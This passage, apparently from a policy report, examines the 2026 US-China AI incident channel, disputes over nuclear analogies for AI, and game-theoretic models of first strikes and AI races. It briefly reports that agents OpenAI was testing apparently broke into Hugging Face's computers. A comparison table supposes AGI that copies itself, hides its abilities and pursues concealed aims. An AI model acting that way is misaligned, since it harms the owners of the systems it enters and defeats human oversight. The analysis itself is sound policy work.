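In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for such warnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, California, where Xi Jinping seemed convinced that they needed an emergency line. At a meeting in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, four people who attended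 told the newspaper. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model able to break into many kinds of computer systems, alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

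The September agreement sets up regular talks on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them an AI dialogue. The article explains that Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks concern only systems far beyond human ability. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not specified when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

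| | 1963 hotline | 2026 AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Slow messages during the Cuban missile crisis | Alarm over Mythos |
| The agreement | Specified the route and equipment | Left the workings open |
| Opening | About ten weeks after signature | Still in preparation seven weeks after the announcement |
| Likely message | An explanation of a military movement | A warning about an AI system |
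| Who learns the facts first | Mostly governments | Mostly AI companies |

A 1971 agreement is a closer precedent than the hotline. Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Both sides could recognise such an event, and their armed forces would report it. AI incidents have no equally clear definition, and experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the target of the Hugging Face intrusion had been Chinese, the incident would probably have required a call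 under Triolo's test but might not have under Chan's.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, warnings could come late. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dated the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery that its own agents had probably been responsible to 20 July. A government relying on OpenAI would have had nothing definite to tell anyone for a week. Companies and governments may also prefer to keep quiet. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident until two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A warning about an AI failure might reveal how advanced the system was, and Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

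China's record with emergency lines is another reason for doubt. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has sometimes cut off military contacts to show displeasure, so a channel is least dependable in a crisis. Reporting an AI accident might be easier than discussing a military confrontation, since the same system could harm both countries, but nobody has tested this.

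The agreement covers a small part of the first step in Mazarr's proposal. The two governments will discuss shared dangers, but they have announced no promise to leave each other's AI projects alone. Formal limits look further off. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. That might help with weapons, but it would not separate a dangerous research project from a commercial one when both use the same model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may already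 be close to the most the relationship allows.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover best practices for testing advanced models and ways to keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported that Trump and Xi planned to take the talks further in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Pacific leaders on 18–19 November. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. Before using it, the governments would have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents and each name an office to respond.

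## The case that nuclear analogies mislead

MAIM's supporters, the advocates of resilience and the diplomats who agreed on an AI incident channel all start from the rivalry between nuclear powers. Some critics think AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so policies designed for bombs will fail or do damage when governments apply them to software. Others fear that governments will hurry if they believe they are in a nuclear-style race, and that hurried developers are more likely to build a misaligned system.

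### Closer to electricity than to the bomb

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world only as fast as people learn to use it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but firms have to build products around it, test them, retrain their staff and satisfy regulators. Factory owners saw little gain from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the savings came only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines.

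Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's main economic effects to take decades, and think a country's power will depend partly on how well it spreads AI through its economy. On this view, no country would gain a lasting lead as soon as its laboratory passed some threshold.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) compare the two technologies in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. (This is Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, not Herman Kahn of RAND.) For governments, the bomb matters far more than any other use of nuclear physics, and nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and Horowitz and Kahn expect most of its military uses to be tasks such as supporting decisions. Nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, so the countries that had them could control who else got them, but AI has no such ingredient.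 Even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas an AI model somewhat worse than the best is only somewhat less useful.

The American government owned the Manhattan Project's plants and every bomb they produced, but private companies build the leading AI models and make money by selling access to as many customers as they can. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. AGI would also be harder to detect than a bomb. An American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days, but no existing instrument would detect AGI in a foreign laboratory.

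### What non-proliferation would require

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, as a model for governing AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that enforcing nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and has worked as well as it has only because it is so hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. To keep powerful AI from spreading, governments would have to license developers and ban the release of downloadable models, and might end up restricting researchers' movements. As training became cheaper, more people could build what the rules forbade, so the rules would have to keep tightening.

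Kapoor and Narayanan see encryption as a precedent for AI. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the restrictions, partly because of court rulings, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that restricting AI would leave a few firms supplying everybody, so that one flaw would expose all their customers at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

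Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on the kind of body that already sets standards for widely available products, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization. But airlines want safe flights almost as much as their regulators do. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager conclude in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that governance below the level of the state is insufficient when people gain more from a harmful act than they lose by breaking the norm against it. A developer that hoped to dominate its rivals would have that incentive.

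The general-purpose objection is convincing for the AI that companies sell today, but it leaves out much of what worries the strategists. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they reject the comparison with nuclear weapons only for non-military AI. For accidents, they prefer to compare AI with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race because the country that ran an unsafe reactor suffered most of the harm. This reasoning is weaker when accidents cross borders. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden, and agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into another company's computers.

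The argument from slow adoption has a similar limit, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. An attacker, unlike a factory owner, doesn't have to reorganise anything before doing harm. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. If it did, possessing superintelligence would matter as much as possessing the bomb. So the objection depends partly on whether AI will keep advancing in small steps, which Mazarr and MAIM's supporters disagree about.

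### Can talk of a race create one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous whether or not a race was under way. A government that thinks its rival is racing starts a crash programme. The rival notices and starts one too, so the first government's belief becomes true even if it was false before. Both now have less time for testing and less reason to tell each other about faults, so either is more likely to produce a misaligned system.

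Several of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb project had fled Hitler and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but the work went on. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to have left on grounds of conscience. Western physicists had also stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission to keep their research from Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that these papers had disappeared from American and British journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

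In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. Soon afterwards, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the assumptions behind a race to AGI also show why it is dangerous. The more decisive the advantage AGI would bring, the more reason rivals have to attack the leading country, which may also lose control of a system it built in haste.

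Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so how leaders talk about the race wouldn't change their choice. Root's simplest model of American and Chinese sabotage has this structure. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other won't. Leaders who expect a race because of Cold War comparisons could therefore start one.

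Nobody has measured how much arms race rhetoric affects what governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of "shrill U.S.-China arms race rhetoric" but see no clear sign that it has slowed regulation, and note that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone. This is only modestly reassuring, because most regulation concerns how people use AI, while the danger of misalignment comes largely from how companies develop it. But AI companies would compete for customers and investors even without the Cold War analogy, and governments that use the analogy can draw on the hotline and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as well as the arms build-up. The objection therefore applies best to officials who remember only the build-up.

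### How a comparison steers policy

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and technology, has examined how analogies influence policymakers. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, he lists 55 comparisons for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and a new kind of electricity. Each directs attention to different problems. Officials who see AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will look for races between states and for proliferation. Those who see it as the new electricity are more likely to ask which industries will use it and who will lose income.

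A comparison can also outlast the debate that produced it. American military planners described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this helped expand the military's role in computer security and justify setting up US Cyber Command.

The size of the effect is less certain. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which researchers described crime to some participants as a beast and to others as a virus. The beast group was more likely to recommend tougher policing, and the virus group gave more weight to measures resembling public health. But most people in both groups still favoured law and order. The experiment tested reactions to a short text, so it is little evidence of how an analogy affects officials who have used it for years.

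Maas doesn't want people to stop using analogies, and doubts that they could. In his view a comparison can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose, and the danger is adopting one without noticing the alternatives. By that standard, anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI should first ask what the IAEA's inspectors measure, and whether AI developers have anything similar that inspectors could measure.

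### The defenders' replies

McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that analogies with nuclear arms control have come back at a time when several of the actual treaties have collapsed. Defenders of these analogies accept that a model is not a bomb, but deny that this difference is enough to reject the comparison.

One reply is that AI does have a scarce ingredient, at least for now. Developers train the most capable models on huge numbers of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty and methods for finding existing chips and monitoring them. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, that Chinese firms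 may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

Both sides have a point, because the chip bottleneck limits some activities much more than others. A government that controls chips can slow a rival's attempt to train the largest models, which is what strategists fear most. It can do far less about someone who runs a copy of a finished model on relatively few chips. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls as a modest and defensible step, but think they gain only months. Those months could still be useful if a government spent them repairing its computer networks, as Kapoor and Narayanan want.

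Another reply is that analysts can borrow a method without believing that the two technologies are alike. Wohlstetter asked whether a force could still do its job after an attack, and an official can ask the same of a hospital's computers. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses nuclear weapons as one case among several. It examines how countries weigh a weapon's military value against its horrors, and whether the parties could agree on clear limits. States banned chemical weapons but kept the more destructive nuclear ones, largely because they considered nuclear weapons more useful. This suggests that governments would find AI hardest to give up if it proved decisive in war. RAND has compared AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as well as nuclear technology, which makes it less likely that one comparison will determine the conclusion.

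This defence works better for some methods than for others. An official can ask whether a system would survive an attack without knowing much about the attacker. But a model of deterrence includes assumptions about the opponent, and these fit a rival government better than an AI system.

### Nuclear history was untidy too

Critics and defenders of the analogy both tend to compare AI with the nuclear order of the late 1960s onward, with its treaties, inspectors and hotlines. In the 1940s the technology looked much harder to govern. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to secure the world's best uranium for the United States and Britain, and thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union did it in four, using uranium from Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Countries could also build a bomb without testing it. The United States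 had never tested the design it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa later built six weapons without an acknowledged test.

The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology failed. In March 1946 a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone could not prevent a race, because the same mines and plants could supply reactors or bombs. They proposed that an international authority own or manage these facilities. That June, President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a revised plan to the United Nations. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

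Soviet leaders wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. They were also reluctant to admit foreign inspectors or to lose their veto in a body where the United States had far more allies. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy tested two nuclear bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, negotiations went on until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 ended any chance of a central authority. In 1952 the United Nations dissolved the commission responsible for the talks. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the proposed authority.

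People draw different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes it as a sign that countries will not give up sovereignty even when doing so would be in everyone's interest. Guerreschi, who heads a coalition for a "Baruch Plan for AI", thinks a better treaty-making process could succeed. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) covers the period from 1944 to 1951. Its abstract reports that radical schemes for control can attract wide support, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical". That is a reason not to take public endorsements of AI treaties at face value.

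The Baruch Plan's most useful lesson for AI is probably about the order of its steps. The United States, which was ahead, asked other countries to accept controls first and promised to disarm later. Even if it had kept the promise, its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. An American proposal to freeze AI development while the United States leads would look much the same to Chinese officials, who, according to Jake Sullivan, already see offers of limits as a trap.

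The two superpowers cooperated later, and on a narrower goal. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how they became tacit partners in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. They could agree on this because neither had to give up its own weapons. By analogy, the United States and China might find it easier to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists than on limiting each other.

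Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen or more countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. He lists many other projects that states dropped or never built, including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb with 670,000 times the yield of the one used on Hiroshima. He argues that people underestimate restraint because failed treaties are easier to remember than weapons nobody built.

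In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) had earlier taken encouragement from nuclear history, arguing that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can persuade governments to accept arms control. He does not expect the same success with AI. Governments have found it easier to abandon a technology when it needed many years of work before yielding a profitable product, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weak or missing for AI, which already earns money at every stage.

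Another weakness of his list as a guide to AGI is that many of the abandoned weapons had good substitutes. The United States could drop the nuclear-powered bomber because it had ordinary bombers and missiles. It is hard to find a major power that gave up a decisive weapon with nothing to replace it. Governments that came to see AGI as decisive would be more like the superpowers, which kept their bombs, than like the many countries that gave up their nuclear programmes.

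### Feature by feature

Some differences between AGI and nuclear weapons arise even if AGI does exactly what a government tells it, while others appear only if it acts on its own goals.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AGI as a tool of states | AGI as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies, perhaps under state direction | A company or government at first, and later perhaps the system itself |
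| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips and large data centres, for now | The same for training, but far fewer chips to run a copy |
| Copying | Every weapon needs its own material | Anyone with the file and enough chips can run it | The system might copy itself |
| Evidence that it exists | Usually a detectable test | No agreed test | No agreed test, and the system might hide its abilities |
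| Value of a crude version | Very high | Modest, unless there is a decisive threshold | Unknown |
| Peaceful uses | Share materials with weapons, but inspectors can measure them | Often run on the same models as military uses | The system might do useful work while pursuing other aims |
| Who decides on an attack | A government | A government | Possibly the system |
| Who can stop it | Whoever holds the codes and keys | Its owner, or a rival willing to sabotage it | Its owner, if people have kept control |

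## When does striking or racing first pay?

Governments that fear a race have to weigh what they could gain by moving first against what they could lose by waiting. Cold War analysts used simple mathematics to model this choice for nuclear attacks, and in the past decade others have done the same for AI. In both kinds of model, a country that would prefer peace or caution may attack or hurry because it thinks its rival is likely to. Whether it does depends largely on how sure of this it would have to be.

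### How likely must an attack be?

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational enemies could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. Schelling (1980) begins the chapter version, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

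The calculation is easiest to follow in a game between two identical countries. If neither strikes, neither loses anything. A country that strikes first suffers a loss a, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back. A country that is struck first suffers a larger loss, b. If both strike at once, each loses the average of a and b.

| Cost to a country | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
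| It holds back | 0 | b |
| It strikes | a | (a + b)/2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival will strike. The expected loss is pb from holding back and (1 − p)a + p(a + b)/2 from striking, so striking has the lower expected loss when p is greater than 2a/(a + b). If a is 60 and b is 100, a government should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 75 percent likely. If a surprise attack would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, so that a is only 20, the threshold falls to one in three. A government in that position might want peace, believe that its rival probably does too, and still expect to lose less by attacking.

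Schelling's own numbers lead to the same formula, with a threshold of 50 percent. He gave each side some known chance of attacking when it ought to hold back, through madness, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. He found that rational players' fears do not increase each other. If both chances are below the threshold, both sides hold back, and since each knows this, neither has any further reason to fear an attack. If one side's chance is above the threshold, the other attacks for certain, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. So with a threshold of 75 percent, a rise in the chance from 74 to 76 percent starts a war, while a rise from 30 to 70 percent changes neither side's policy.

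Being good at surprise attacks can even leave a country worse off. Its ability gives it a reason to strike, its rival knows this and strikes too, and both lose a peace they might have kept. Schelling concluded that such a country should visibly weaken its own ability to attack by surprise, or pay to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

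Each side's fear increases the other's when it affects how they interpret warnings. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. A more frightened government will act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and also acts on weaker evidence. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but the agreement would be hard to enforce because neither could observe how long the other would wait. A government watching a rival's AI laboratories would face the same choice about when to act, and its rival couldn't observe that choice either.

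### What protected weapons change

A force that can survive an attack and strike back raises a, the enemy's loss from attacking first. If enough missiles would survive to raise that loss from 60 to 90, attacking first is worthwhile for the enemy only when its chance of being attacked is above about 95 percent. If a equals b, striking first is never worthwhile. Missile submarines could give both sides this protection, so Schelling thought the US Navy should hope there was no way to detect them, even though it had to search hard for one.

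Schelling also showed that larger arsenals can be safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at its force has an even chance of destroying one. To leave it with fewer than 100, an attacker would need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. A treaty with a high ceiling would thus be harder to cheat on than one with a low ceiling. He called the example greatly simplified and did not offer it as a case for arms races. Thirty years later, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler 1988) reached a related conclusion about the actual American and Soviet forces. It found no undue instability, but warned that reducing the number of weapons might reduce stability unless the two sides also based the remaining weapons more safely.

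Glenn Kent and David Thaler turned the comparison into an index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). For each superpower, they divided its loss if it struck first by its loss if it was struck first, then multiplied the two ratios. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, and an index near 0 means that at least one side gains a great deal. Multiplying the ratios makes sense because one side's temptation to strike is enough to frighten the other. In the game above, the index is 0.04 when a is 20, 0.36 when a is 60, and 0.81 when a is 90.

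The index is useful for judging new weapons. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) found that nationwide missile defences generally weakened stability if a superpower built them in competition with the other's missiles. This was the worry behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If defences reduced the loss from being attacked from 100 to 90 and the loss from striking first from 60 to 30, the threshold for attacking would fall from 75 to 50 percent.

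But the index measures the temptation to strike that the weapons create, not the chance of war. Two close allies with vulnerable missiles would score badly and still be in no danger. The index also assumes that leaders compare costs. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, considered reasons for striking that have more to do with desperation and fatalism than with calculation.

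### Why an advantage need not bring war

In 1989 the political scientist Robert Powell challenged the idea that an advantage in striking first must make a crisis unstable. In the game above, a government can only strike or hold back, but in a real crisis it can also give way. Powell included this choice in his model and found that a crisis could end peacefully even though whoever struck first would do better in a war.

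In the more dangerous of the two sets of numbers, a is 20 and b is 100. Suppose that giving way ends the crisis at a loss of 30. Holding back then has a smaller expected loss than giving way as long as the chance of attack is below 30 percent. Above 30 percent, giving way is better than either holding back or striking. Striking is therefore never the best choice, although it would be if the chance of attack were above one in three and giving way were not an option. Striking becomes the best choice at some chance of attack only if the loss from giving way is more than about 33.

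Khrushchev gave way in 1962 when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba, partly in return for an American promise not to invade the island. He could bear to do so because the Soviet Union remained a nuclear power. Giving way might be much harder in a contest over AGI. If governments believed that the first country to build it would dominate the others for good, abandoning the race might seem almost as bad as losing a war. Giving way also doesn't help a government that expects to be attacked anyway.

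### Racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the most progress wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of precaution, so a winner that took no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

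A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1. The value of a rival's safe victory lies somewhere between, depending on how hostile the teams are. Under these rules, two teams with skills drawn at random between 0 and 1 would face the following chances of disaster:

| Value of a rival's safe victory | Neither team knows either team's skill | Both teams know both skills |
|---|---|---|
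| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Hostility has a large effect because a team that sees some good in its rival's success has less reason to take chances to prevent it. When both teams know who is ahead, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it were more careful, the other team would cut its own precautions and overtake it. A leader ahead by 0.3 takes precautions of only 0.3 if the teams are completely hostile, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. When neither team knows who is ahead, both take moderate precautions. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

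The result about information weakens the hope that better intelligence would calm a race. But the teams in this model learn how skilled their rivals are, whereas an inspector would mainly report whether a rival was taking its promised precautions. Inspections might therefore help even if learning about rivals' skill did harm.

### RAND's model of the race to AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, objected that the earlier model left out why teams invest as they do. They built one around a government's decision whether to speed up. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. It gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B, by adopting the technology later. (These are benefits, unlike the costs a and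 b above.)

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c, which represents the dangers of haste. Abraham and colleagues count loss of control, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and conflict between great powers among these dangers.

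Suppose first that the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same can expect (A + B)/2. If it accelerates instead, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value of the better odds a country gets by speeding up. If this value exceeds the shared harm, speeding up is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared harm is larger, they are in a coordination game, like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

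If the rival accelerates, a country that stays at the baseline can expect xA + (1 − x)B − c, and one that joins the race can expect (A + B)/2 − c. The shared loss c appears in both expressions and cancels, so joining always gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), however large c is.

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, that gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The next table gives both countries' expected results when c is 10 and when it is 20, with a country's own result first and its rival's second.

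| Shared cost | One's own choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | Baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| c = 10 | Accelerate | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |
| c = 20 | Baseline | 60, 60 | 24, 56 |
| c = 20 | Accelerate | 56, 24 | 40, 40 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When c is 20, a country loses 4 by accelerating while its rival holds back, so holding back together is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Accelerating together is also an equilibrium, because a country that stopped alone would fall from 40 to 24.

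A government that is unsure what its rival will do will hold back only if it thinks the probability that the rival will also hold back is at least 16/c. That threshold is 80 percent when c is 20, 50 percent when c is 32, and 10 percent when c is 160. Racing remains an equilibrium at every level of risk, but as the risk grows, a government needs less trust in its rival before it will hold back. This resembles Schelling's threshold for striking first, except that here the shared danger, rather than a second-strike force, reduces the trust required.

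The advantage of being first matters as much as the risk. If latecomers could copy AGI easily, so that B was 80, speeding up would be worth only 0.2 × 20, or 4, and even a small shared loss would make restraint possible. Abraham and colleagues also allow that coming second might be an advantage, or that minor accidents might turn the public against a hurried programme and slow it down. They note that China may be concentrating more on spreading the use of AI than on being first to the most advanced models, in which case the two governments may not be competing for quite the same goal.

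### How bad must the danger be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result by another route. Two powers each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. If the rival pauses, building is the better choice only when the chance of disaster is below 50 percent, assuming disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the chance must be below 10 percent.

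The post is partly a reply to a commentator who claimed that governments could agree to stop only if they thought the chance of doom was well above 50 percent. That claim holds only if extinction is no worse than victory is good, an assumption few governments would accept. The post adds that several heads of leading AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, or at least called it non-negligible. But company heads don't sign treaties, and a person may give a figure in an interview without acting on it. One commenter also pointed out that a leader who expected AI to extend his own life might value winning far more than the model allows.

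The critical chance doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country whose rival has paused isn't at risk of losing. The fear of losing matters only when a country thinks its rival will go ahead, which is why the teacher regards verification and assurance as the hard part of any agreement. Both models support the same policy, since governments that already fear the technology mainly need ways to convince each other that they have stopped.

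### Does a second racer add danger?

In the RAND model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any level of risk because the cost c is assumed to be the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once its rival has started racing, a country adds no harm by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change.

Suppose that a second racer adds a further cost, d, to both countries. Joining a race now gains 16 − d, so if d is greater than 16, a country does better to stay out. If d is 20, the outcomes change as follows:

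| Shared cost c | Second racer adds nothing | Second racer adds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Both race | One races and the other holds back |
| 20 | Both race, or both hold back | Both hold back |

The top right cell is a game of chicken. When c is 10, a country facing a racer gets 34 by holding back and 30 by racing too, so each would like to race while the other holds back. That could be dangerous, since either might try to commit to racing first. When c is 20, each country does best to hold back whatever the other does, so neither races.

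A second racer would probably add danger. Two hurried projects mean two systems that might escape control, and the leader would have less time for testing with a rival close behind than it would have alone. A commenter on the philosophy teacher's post points out that if the losing side's misaligned AI could also cause a disaster, mutual pausing could become the only equilibrium. But if the first superintelligence would immediately stop every other project, only the winner's system would matter, and the extra danger might be small.

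Even then, the RAND model overstates the case for joining a race in one respect. Both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country gets there first. That makes sense for the danger of war, but less for misalignment, since a carefully built AGI should be safer. If they lost c only when an accelerating country won, a careful country facing a racing rival would avoid the loss 30 percent of the time. Accelerating would then be worthwhile against a racing rival only if c were less than about 53, and against a careful rival only if c were less than about 23. The result would be a prisoner's dilemma below 23 and a coordination game from 23 to 53, while above 53 restraint would be better whatever the rival did. Which assumption is more accurate depends on which danger c mainly represents, and the model combines all the dangers in one number.

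### Races that last for years

In practice, governments can change their pace from year to year. Abraham and colleagues therefore also describe a game in rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, each country earns something from ordinary progress. Let r be the chance that a round passes without AGI, C what a country earns in a round when both are careful, and F what it earns by accelerating against a careful rival. If each country fixes its pace in advance, mutual care is stable when

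((1 − r)/r) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With c at 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful work has to yield about 0.67 more per round than accelerating for restraint to hold, on a scale where AGI itself is worth 100. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield 6 more. So restraint is easier while both governments think AGI is some way off. An agreement would matter most when AGI seemed close, but it would also be under the most strain then.

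Accelerating probably earns more than restraint in most rounds, because AI companies sell each new model along the way. If c is 20 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving per round, restraint fails once accelerating earns 0.44 more per round. Ordinary commercial profits could therefore undo an agreement even between governments that took the catastrophic risk seriously.

Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. This helps if AGI still seems distant and both countries do better in each period when both are careful than when both race. But a country can only punish cheating that it notices, so the threat needs the same means of verification as a treaty.

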